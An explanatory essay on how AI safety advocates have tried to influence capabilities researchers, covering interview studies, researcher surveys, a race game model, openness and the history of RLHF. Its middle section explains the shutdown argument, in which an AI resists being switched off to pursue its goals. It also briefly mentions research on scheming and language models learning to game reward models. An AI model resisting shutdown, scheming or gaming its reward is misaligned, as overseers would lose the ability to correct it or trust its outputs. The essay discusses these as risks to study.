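# How AI safety advocates have tried to influence capabilities research, and what openness and governance can add

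## Safety advocates, capabilities researchers and what counts as influence

Most AI research is capabilities research, meant to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply. Some people worry that sufficiently capable systems could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm, up to human extinction. Safety advocates are people who act on this worry through research, persuasion or policy, inside or outside AI companies. For more than a decade they have tried to change what capabilities researchers do. They have argued with these researchers in private, taken jobs alongside them, held back results, signed open letters, drafted company policies, resigned in public and lobbied for laws. They usually target the frontier laboratories, which are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

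Much of the field grew out of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. For years the people around him did not want public attention because they feared it might set off the race they hoped to prevent, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. Most academics at the time dismissed the subject as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. By September 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) was describing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) as a former fringe obsession that everyone was suddenly talking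 about.

### Two groups, often in one building

Safety research is still a small part of the field. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences and found that the safety share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The fairly broad definition of safety covered alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend) as well as interpreting and securing highly capable systems. The share may be lower inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, puts the number at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at four laboratories, or 3.4%, but this count is rough, and the summary adds that the companies have no common definition of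 a safety job.

Safety advocates and capabilities researchers work in the same laboratories, and some people have been both. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that gave the field much of its technical agenda; he later led the scaling-up of OpenAI's language models, and he now runs Anthropic. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recalls that the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had set up both its technical safety team and a secretive team that was trying to build general intelligence, which some staff called the "danger team". The essay concludes that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. That is probably right as a way of classifying people, but it matters less for judging influence, because a request to delay a model still has a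 sender and a recipient when both work in the same office.

Where the groups publish affects whom they can persuade. Academic capabilities researchers build reputations at the big machine-learning conferences, and increasingly through preprints that circulate on social media before peer review. Safety researchers post preprints too, but some publish first, or only, on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where even professional alignment researchers aren't guaranteed membership. They usually give speed as the reason. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. In 2023, non-academic safety researchers gave Krueger other reasons: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked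 with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were all too busy and didn't want to write them.

Safety and capabilities work are also funded differently. Frontier laboratories pay their technical staff about five times the average computer-science doctoral stipend, judging by OpenAI's median. Safety work outside the companies relies on donors, many of them close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to put money where it will do the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy, and also Transformer's main funder), has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI since January 2024. Safety researchers inside a laboratory, by contrast, are paid by the company they hope to restrain.

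### Four things an attempt can change

An attempt at influence can work at one level and fail at the next, so it helps to keep four levels apart.

- **Beliefs**: what researchers and executives think about the risks. Surveys and interviews measure this, within the limits of who answers.
- **Research topics**: what people choose to work on. Counts of papers, staff and applications give some idea.
- **Company practice**: what a laboratory tests, secures, discloses or declines to release. The evidence is in published policies and in what the company does when a policy becomes inconvenient.
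- **The pace of development**: how soon more capable systems arrive. This is what many advocates care about most, and it has no agreed unit.

Silva's figures show that change at one level doesn't guarantee change at another, because a field can add a great deal of safety research without reducing its other research. The safety share of conference papers grew more than twelvefold in five years, which is a large change in research topics. But the total number of papers nearly tripled over the same years, so the number of papers on other topics rose from about 6,900 to about 18,900.

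It is harder to measure how much of the AI laboratories' own research is about safety. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. By this count, the safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, the reverse of the two companies' reputations. Commenters soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. A deeper objection was that the laboratories publish very little of their work on frontier capabilities, so nobody outside knows how much research they do in total.

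### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual influence is the difference between what a laboratory did and what it would have done if nobody had tried to influence it. Only what the laboratory did is observable.

An experiment can test whether an argument changes people's beliefs by comparing those who read it with those who don't. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave 111 AI experts one of four passages at random and asked about their views before and after. One passage was an ordinary magazine article that never mentioned extinction, so its readers could serve as a comparison group. Influence on companies is harder to test because nobody can randomly assign laboratories to receive an open letter. A company that adopts a safeguard after a campaign may have already wanted it for fear of lawsuits or bad press, or may have been responding to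 a regulator or its own staff in the same month. The campaign may also have led the company to act half a year sooner, which counts as influence but is much less than the campaigners will be tempted to claim.

The people best placed to judge influence also tend to have a stake in the answer. *What just happened?* describes "extremely motivated reasoning" inside AI companies about what would have happened without the speaker's own work. There are many possible alternatives, and it is easy to pick a flattering one. A common defence of building something risky is that someone else would have built it anyway. Suppose three laboratories could each build it, and any one of them would if the other two held back. Each can then truthfully claim that its own restraint would not have prevented it from being built, even though restraint by all three would have. According to the essay, the likely "someone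 else" was often another group of safety-minded researchers making the same excuse.

A claim of influence is still fairly strong when it meets four conditions, though few real cases meet them all. The request must have been made in writing before the change, the change must match it in detail, the company must have given something up to make the change, and a comparable company that nobody pressed must not have made it.

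### Why influence might be limited

Advocates and their critics have offered at least six explanations for why laboratories have not changed more. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

**Researchers reject the arguments.** If this is the obstacle, people who change their minds should change their work, and the laboratories whose leaders worry most should be the slowest. The survey evidence on opinion is mixed. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that only 3% of AI researchers in mid-2024 named existential risk as their greatest worry, while 77% of Field's much smaller sample thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The explanation looks weak for the frontier laboratories, whose leaders publicly warn of catastrophe and keep building.

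**They accept the arguments but have incentives not to act on them.** If so, concern can rise for years without changing behaviour, and we would expect laboratories to grant requests that require little sacrifice and refuse those that require a lot. Commercial pressure has grown. The research group Epoch AI analysed job postings and found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings within a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

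**Competition punishes any company that slows.** This resembles the incentives explanation but implies a different remedy. Companies that race only because their rivals do should welcome a rule that binds everyone, while those that race because it is profitable should fight it. The explanation also predicts that pressure will fall on the wrong firms. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that public shaming would do most damage to the companies most susceptible to shame. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe) similarly argues that if scientists show that a new safeguard is necessary and no government enforces it, only the cautious laboratories will adopt it.

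**Advocates talk mostly to each other.** A survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about their community's big mistakes, and Transformer reports that the chief complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. Roytburg and Miller (2025) provide some firmer evidence of a related divide. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they mapped co-authorship among safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They did not measure ties to capabilities researchers, and insularity is a weaker explanation there because safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the frontier laboratories. If insularity matters, it should matter most for academics and the public, and these new audiences should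 change their views once advocates address them.

**Requests are too vague to act on.** Roytburg and Miller describe engineers making this complaint about AI ethics, since they cannot tell from a call for "justice" which line of code to change. A call to "be careful with superintelligence" has the same defect. If this explanation is right, laboratories will more often grant requests that name an action, a date and a way to check than equally burdensome requests that do not. The requests compared must be equally burdensome because specific requests also tend to be small, so their success could equally well support the explanation from incentives.

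**Safety work turns into product work.** On this account, advocates get what they ask for, but it doesn't help. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer in some respects and also much easier to sell. If this is right, safety teams and budgets should grow while the pace of development holds steady or rises.

### An illustration: two companies, fast or slow

An invented example shows what competition alone can do. Two companies each choose to develop AI fast or slow. The numbers are the companies' payoffs, with company A's first. They leave out effects on everyone else, including anyone an accident would hurt.

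| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B goes slow, company A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 0 by going slow. Going fast is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and by symmetry the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both went slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Persuading the companies that mutual slowness is better does not change the outcome, because they already agree.

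Going fast could carry a penalty *p*, such as a fine, lost customers, departing staff or a bad conscience. Against a slow rival, going fast would then yield 4 − *p* and going slow would yield 3, so going slow is better when *p* is above 1. Against a fast rival, going fast would yield 2 − *p* and going slow would yield 0, so going slow is better only when *p* is above 2. If *p* is above 2, each company slows whatever the other does. If *p* is between 1 and 2, there are two stable outcomes, both slow and both fast, and which one the companies reach depends on trust.

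How much A needs to trust B depends on the penalty for going fast, *p*. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will go slow. A's expected payoff is 3*q* from going slow and 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − *p*, or 2 + 2*q* − *p*, from going fast. Going slow is therefore better for A when *q* is greater than 2 − *p*. With a penalty of 1.2, A must be more than 80% sure that B will go slow; with a penalty of 1.8, more than 20% is enough. Pressure and trust can partly replace each other, at least while the penalty stays in this range.

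The example also illustrates the worry about shame. Suppose only A feels the penalty. B still goes fast whatever A does. If *p* is 1.5, A gets 0.5 for going fast and 0 for going slow, so it keeps racing for a smaller payoff. If *p* is 2.5, A slows down and gets 0, while B gets 4. This gives some support to the demand that chief executives commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does too. Transformer mocks that demand a little for its hedging, and it makes a poor slogan, but it is a demand for the one outcome in the table that both companies want.

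Real races have more rounds and more uncertainty. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between a safe step, worth 1.0 units of progress, and an unsafe step, worth 1.5, without knowing when the race will end. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100 but also faces a risk built up by its own unsafe steps. A company that finishes behind never faces that risk, no matter how many unsafe steps it took. Speed in this game is therefore both an advantage and a gamble, which is closer to how safety advocates see the real race.

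### Three kinds of openness

The word "open" covers three different acts.

Openness about methods means publishing a system's algorithms, data and training recipe. It lets competent rivals reproduce results and academics check them. Universities depend on it, but frontier laboratories mostly abandoned it when the work became valuable. According to one commenter on Finke's analysis, they now rarely share research that would improve frontier models, though many still publish safety work, some of it commercially useful.

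Openness of weights means releasing the trained parameters, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it and modify it, including by training away its safeguards, without understanding how the developer made it, and the developer can't recall the released model. A company can release weights without disclosing its methods, or the reverse.

Transparency about risk means disclosing dangers, incidents and safety practices: what a model did in testing, what went wrong after release, which safeguards the company actually uses. Most of this helps nobody build a stronger model. (There are exceptions, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack is also a lesson.)

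In the two-company example, the three would affect different numbers. Shared methods or weights let a slower company catch up, which shrinks the reward for going fast alone. They also let a third and a fourth company into the race. Transparency affects *q*, each company's confidence that the other is going slow, but only if the disclosures are believable. That condition is hard to meet when a company edits its own disclosures. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. He said researchers there learned not to start projects that they didn't expect to get cleared.

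## Persuading machine-learning researchers one conversation at a time

The easiest way to try to influence capabilities researchers is to talk to them. Nobody has to change jobs, hold back a paper or win a vote, and an advocate can start with any researcher who answers an email. Two people who did this often enough in the early 2020s to leave a useful record were Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen who later started Apollo Research. Both were encouraged by how willing researchers were to listen, but they saw much less change in what the researchers did.

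### The Gates interviews

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes interviews with 97 AI researchers, held in February and March 2022 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the biggest machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. Gates recruited by cold email, held the interviews by video call and paid participants. Most of the interviewees were young academics, and few of them could decide what a frontier laboratory would build next. Their average age was 31, and 38 of them were doctoral students, while only three were full professors.

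Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, including scientist and chief executive. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said it would, though many thought it would take more than 50 years. Gates then made two arguments, both using the example of an imaginary AI chief executive.

In the alignment argument, you tell the AI executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing harmful side effects. Nobody knows how to turn these wishes into an exact mathematical objective, so a highly intelligent system will end up optimising something a little different from what its designers meant, which is dangerous. In the shutdown argument, the same executive notices that its plans fail whenever someone switches it off. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if you are still running, so the system has a reason to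 prevent shutdown even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same useful sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

Each argument had 55 interviewees who called it valid at least once. Many of them wavered, and 58 called the alignment argument invalid at least once. Some objectors expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI. Others replied that humans have alignment problems too, that companies would test a system before releasing it, that nobody would choose such a bad objective, or that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. Those who objected to the shutdown argument mostly said that designers would pick an objective without this flaw, or that people or other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen interviewees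 thought misuse by humans was the bigger problem.

Most of these objections are predictions about what developers will do, and only a few are about AI's limits. That probably makes them easier to argue about, since an advocate can point to what laboratories test and how many people do the testing. It also helps explain why so many interviewees felt no need to act. They assumed that companies, governments or others were already dealing with the problem.

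In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2023) reports answers from 55 people asked whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested and three already did such work. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a specific research question or some incentive. Gates suspected that many people had heard a narrower question, whether they had enough freedom to add an alignment project to their existing research. The practical lesson is to offer researchers concrete problems close to their own work instead of general philosophy.

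### What the follow-up can show

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to take a new action at work.

Both numbers are self-reports. The interviewer had paid the participants and, by the interviewer's own account, comes across as noticeably friendly, so some participants may have said yes out of politeness. Gates acknowledged that it is hard to know what the new actions were, although comments from people who answered no suggest that they took "action" to mean something substantial, such as a project or a decision.

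The question about beliefs also left out the direction of the change. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, so those who hadn't accepted it must have reported one at a higher rate. Some of them may have been persuaded later, while others may have found the conversation interesting but become surer that the argument was wrong.

The interviews also had no control group. Gates could have interviewed a random half of the participants about an unrelated subject, then sent everyone the same email in July. The difference between the halves would have estimated the effect. Without a control group, we can't tell how many researchers would have changed their minds anyway as AI improved over those months.

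Gates also tended to skip the question about alignment work with interviewees who had rejected the arguments or who thought such advanced AI would never arrive, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 potentially interested researchers are 24% of those who answered but 13% of all 97, and the lower figure is probably closer to the true share for the whole group. The same selection problem affects another encouraging number, the 24 of 58 who said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something.

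Expressions of interest may be a poor measure of success. Twelve people later reported a new action, but none of them had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment work. Thirteen people had said so, and 11 of them answered the follow-up question. With numbers this small, the result could easily be luck. If each of the 11 had a 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one in six chance that none of them did. Admitting to a change of mind looks like a somewhat better sign, since nobody who denied changing their mind later reported a new action.

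Even so, the interviews look like a good use of time. They took between 65 and 97 hours, or five to eight hours for each reported action. If only a third of those actions were real and would not have happened otherwise, the figure rises to between 16 and 24 hours per action, not counting recruitment or payments. That is little time if the actions mattered, but nobody knows whether they did.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

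*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, depending on what counts as one, that Hobbhahn had over several years, mostly with doctoral students. They included short chats, group meetings, invited talks, and two sessions in which he stood beside a poster inviting questions about AI safety. He kept no systematic record of outcomes, so his account is best read as the judgement of an observant practitioner.

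Most people were more open than he had expected. How he began made a large difference. People were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with human extinction, and some suspected he wanted attention. They were more likely to find the subject interesting if he started with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does. He came to avoid mentioning extinction unless someone asked about it. One pitch that usually worked was to point out how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was, and then ask what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood or controlled its successors.

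The technical framing has a drawback that Hobbhahn didn't dwell on. Learning that neural networks are opaque gives a researcher a reason to study their insides, but no particular reason to slow down, withhold a result or support a law, because the case for doing those things depends on how bad the outcome could be. The framing may therefore win people over to safety research without convincing them that the danger is serious enough to justify the more demanding requests.

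Hobbhahn also found that more senior people dismissed the problem more often. He offered several possible reasons: their status depends on their existing field, they had less reason to defer to a doctoral student, and they had lived through earlier waves of hype. But he had talked to only a handful of professors, and other evidence is mixed. Using 2022 survey data, *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks than more experienced researchers did. In Gates's data, age made little difference, and the interviewees who accepted the arguments tended to have stronger citation records and to work at higher-ranked universities.

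More disappointingly, agreement rarely changed anyone's work. Even people who thought AI safety was a really big problem and knew how they could contribute mostly carried on as before. Many preferred to describe their existing topic in safety language, which Hobbhahn admitted he had been tempted to do himself. (Such relabelling could also inflate safety-paper counts such as Silva's.) A doctoral student has to publish to stay in academia, and in 2022 safety was a risky subject to publish on. A few capabilities researchers, including Jacob Coxon, have resigned over the risk, but that is an unusual result of a conversation.

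Hobbhahn stopped trying to convert people. Instead he explained why some researchers worked on safety, described options within the listener's reach, and hoped for the best. In a later comment he reported talking less to academics and more to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, who seemed much more receptive. More of them than he expected spread the message or changed what they did, though he put the share who meaningfully changed their actions at "probably still less than 1 in 10". That is lower than the 15% in Gates's follow-up, but the audiences differ and Hobbhahn's number is a guess. Judging by both figures, a large majority of people who hear the case and find it reasonable will probably do nothing new about it.

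### Does learning about safety make researchers worried?

If researchers are unconcerned because they haven't heard the arguments, more conversations should help. Field tested part of this idea in his 2025 survey of 111 experts. He based the survey's statements about AI risk on the objections in 42 of Gates's interview transcripts. He emailed about 1,090 people, mainly NeurIPS authors, and around a tenth responded. Two-thirds of the sample were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a safety fellowship in Cambridge.

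Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Nearly half (47%) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. 21% knew instrumental convergence that well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the safety ideas better were less likely to dismiss the risks. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of everyone else.

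The correlations only weakly support Field's suggestion that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and a belief was −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in that belief. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the belief that advocates would most like to change.

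There are also good reasons to doubt that the familiarity caused the concern. People who already worry about AI go and read about it, so the concern may have caused the familiarity. Mixing two kinds of people in one sample can also produce a correlation by itself. For example, a sample might include ten safety researchers who all know a concept and all reject the claim that the risks are overstated. It might also include 100 other researchers, of whom 20 know the concept. Half of these 100 accept the claim, and the share is the same among those who know the concept and those who don't. In the combined sample, 10 of the 30 people who know the concept accept the claim (33%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). Teaching the concept would change nobody's mind in this example, but there would still be a gap of 17 percentage points. Field's real sample had about ten safety researchers,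 and they disagreed with that claim far more strongly than the academics did.

Field's randomly assigned readings are a better test. Concern rose slightly after them, but not by enough to rule out chance, and even a vivid scenario of near-term danger produced much the same response as the ordinary magazine article. This is weak evidence that arguments don't work. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly spread, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. Reading for five minutes is also a much weaker treatment than talking for an hour with a friendly expert who answers your objections. The obvious next experiment is to assign the conversations at random, but nobody seems to have run it.

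### What researchers believe about the risks

For several years the usual reference on researchers' beliefs was a survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading venues. They asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

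Critics raised two objections to the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that it may have been biased toward alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that the organisers paid people to respond, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but a much weaker one to O'Donovan and colleagues, who objected to treating AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. A probability of extinction from someone who has barely considered the subject is very weak evidence about extinction, though it does reflect the mood of the field.

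In O'Donovan's 2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, far fewer named existential risk as their greatest worry than named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%) or misinformation (9%). Another 4% worried most about alignment or control, which many safety advocates would count as the same concern as existential risk. Overall, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks. Karanam, who coded most of the answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the existential-risk share was about the same in universities and in industry.

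These results can be consistent with the AI Impacts numbers because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can put a 5% probability on human extinction and still worry more about fake news. Asking for one greatest worry leaves out all the others, while asking for a probability of extinction draws attention to a risk the respondent might never have raised. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15%. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, which counts everyone who opened the survey, but the answers they analysed came from 4.3% of the people they invited. Results can also depend heavily on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average probability of 50.5% before it started.

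Both surveys are now old by the standards of the field. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a stronger position than agreeing that risks deserve attention. It isn't clear how much views have changed, since about half of Field's much smaller sample had already said that we should build AI better than the best human scientists either "eventually, but not soon" or never.

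Interviews give a better picture of what people closer to the frontier think. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at a frontier company. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The interviewers had sought out people who had thought about the subject, and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to talk, so the results can't be generalised to all researchers. But they suggest that many of the people who could most directly slow this work down don't need an advocate to tell them that it is dangerous. Almost all of the 25 favoured transparency measures, but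 they disagreed over whether regulators should set "red lines" that developers must not cross.

### The insularity criticism

Critics argue that safety researchers make outsiders harder to persuade by publishing on their own forums. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had long viewed safety researchers with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn had noticed much the same reaction as an advocate, and compared an overeager pitch to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. LessWrong, one of these forums, carries alignment research alongside posts on transhumanism and confident speculation about how future AIs will reason. David Krueger has warned that some of this material leads established academics to dismiss the forum's contributors as overconfident beginners.

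Critics also question the quality of the research. Academics who work on language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, ignore mainstream venues and then rediscover existing methods. Hobbhahn conceded that academics kept pointing him to useful work on interpretability and robustness that he hadn't known about. Groupthink is another risk. Transformer cites a paper on "scheming" (AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals) whose authors worry that a small, overlapping group of researchers produces most of the evidence and may see what it expects to see. They compare this to research on ape language 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias misled researchers.

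The standard defence is that journals and conferences are too slow, a complaint Hobbhahn later made. Peer review in computer science is also working poorly, and overworked reviewers are giving papers to ChatGPT. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, described the attitude of someone who expects human-level AI within two years: "We can't be standing around writing."

This is a reasonable defence of skipping journals, but it doesn't justify relying on forum posts. In Hobbhahn's experience, academics tended to take a paper seriously, even an unreviewed one, but not a blog post. A preprint avoids the three-month wait, and the modest extra effort of writing one is worthwhile to reach people who would otherwise ignore the argument. But a preprint still lacks the outside scrutiny of good peer review, which is harder to justify for claims as contested as those about scheming.

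Insularity probably explains part of the gap in beliefs. In 2022 only 41% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and one reader of the transcripts worried that safety researchers knew just as little about what mainstream researchers thought. Insularity is a weaker explanation for why behaviour changed so little, because Gates and Hobbhahn talked to mainstream researchers, found people willing to listen, and still saw few of them change their work. Incentives fit that pattern better, since Hobbhahn reported that academics often cared most about how to combine safety research with a career.

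Such careers have since become much easier to find. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. AI also became far more capable over the same period, so some applicants may have come because the danger now seemed real to them rather than because jobs had become available.

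## Safety researchers who helped build language models

Some safety researchers joined the people building powerful AI rather than only talking to them. From 2017, a group at OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. They intended it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. RLHF also helped turn language models into products, most notably ChatGPT, and the people involved still disagree about whether their work made the world safer or only made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

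### How RLHF works

After its main training, a language model predicts what comes next in a text. If you give it a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions because many web pages do that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

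The researchers first had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, some of which had come from OpenAI's customers. They then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, which is ordinary supervised training. The resulting model is roughly what OpenAI would have had without the rest of the method.

Then the researchers had a contractor rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this gathered many judgements quickly. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. As in chess ratings, the difference between two scores gives a probability. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means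 88%.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training a language model too hard to raise its score will lead it to give bad answers that score well. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty, β × log(*p*/*p*₀), from the score. *p* is the probability the model now gives to its answer, *p*₀ is the probability the demonstration-trained model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

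### Why safety researchers wanted it

Gates's interviewees heard that nobody knows how to turn human wishes into an exact mathematical objective. RLHF partly avoids the problem, because people only have to recognise good behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave this as a motivation, citing Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind and included Dario Amodei and Shane Legg.

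The researchers worked with Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, and a reward model learned from these choices. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which a programmer would struggle to write a reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, which mattered because reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive.

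Paul Christiano, the lead author, never expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be enough. A person who can't follow a plan will reward the one that looks best, even if it isn't the best. He and others had ideas for helping people judge AI systems' work. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a person. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. These methods all involve learning from expensive human judgement, which most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought was impractical. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he worked on RLHF partly to remove this objection and get people working on the harder problems. He also thought it would be hard to interest anyone in how RLHF might eventually fail if nobody had built it.

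### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano tried the method on language models in mid-2017, without much success. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI to work on debate, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first RLHF project with language models the next year. Irving then left for DeepMind. Christiano took over, polished the method until it looked ready for products, and left at the start of 2021. (He joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in 2026.)

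InstructGPT came out of this work, and one of its results is still central to the argument. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger but had not been trained on demonstrations or rankings. They still preferred the smaller model when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a few examples. But InstructGPT had gone through both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the improvement.

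Graders preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to a same-size model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. The 73% reflects the gain from the comparisons and reinforcement learning. That gain doesn't seem to come from InstructGPT learning the quirks of its own graders, a worry raised by Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

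Safety and usefulness were hard to separate in this project. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text (21% against 41%), which is good for both honesty and sales. When the two aims conflicted because a user had asked for something harmful, the researchers prioritised helpfulness in training and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

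Richard Ngo's 2026 essay *What just happened?*, written partly from memory, discusses WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. John Schulman, a reinforcement-learning specialist and another author of *Concrete Problems*, was working on it in 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, roughly because a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team remembers telling them the argument was obviously bad. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and someone close to the project described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

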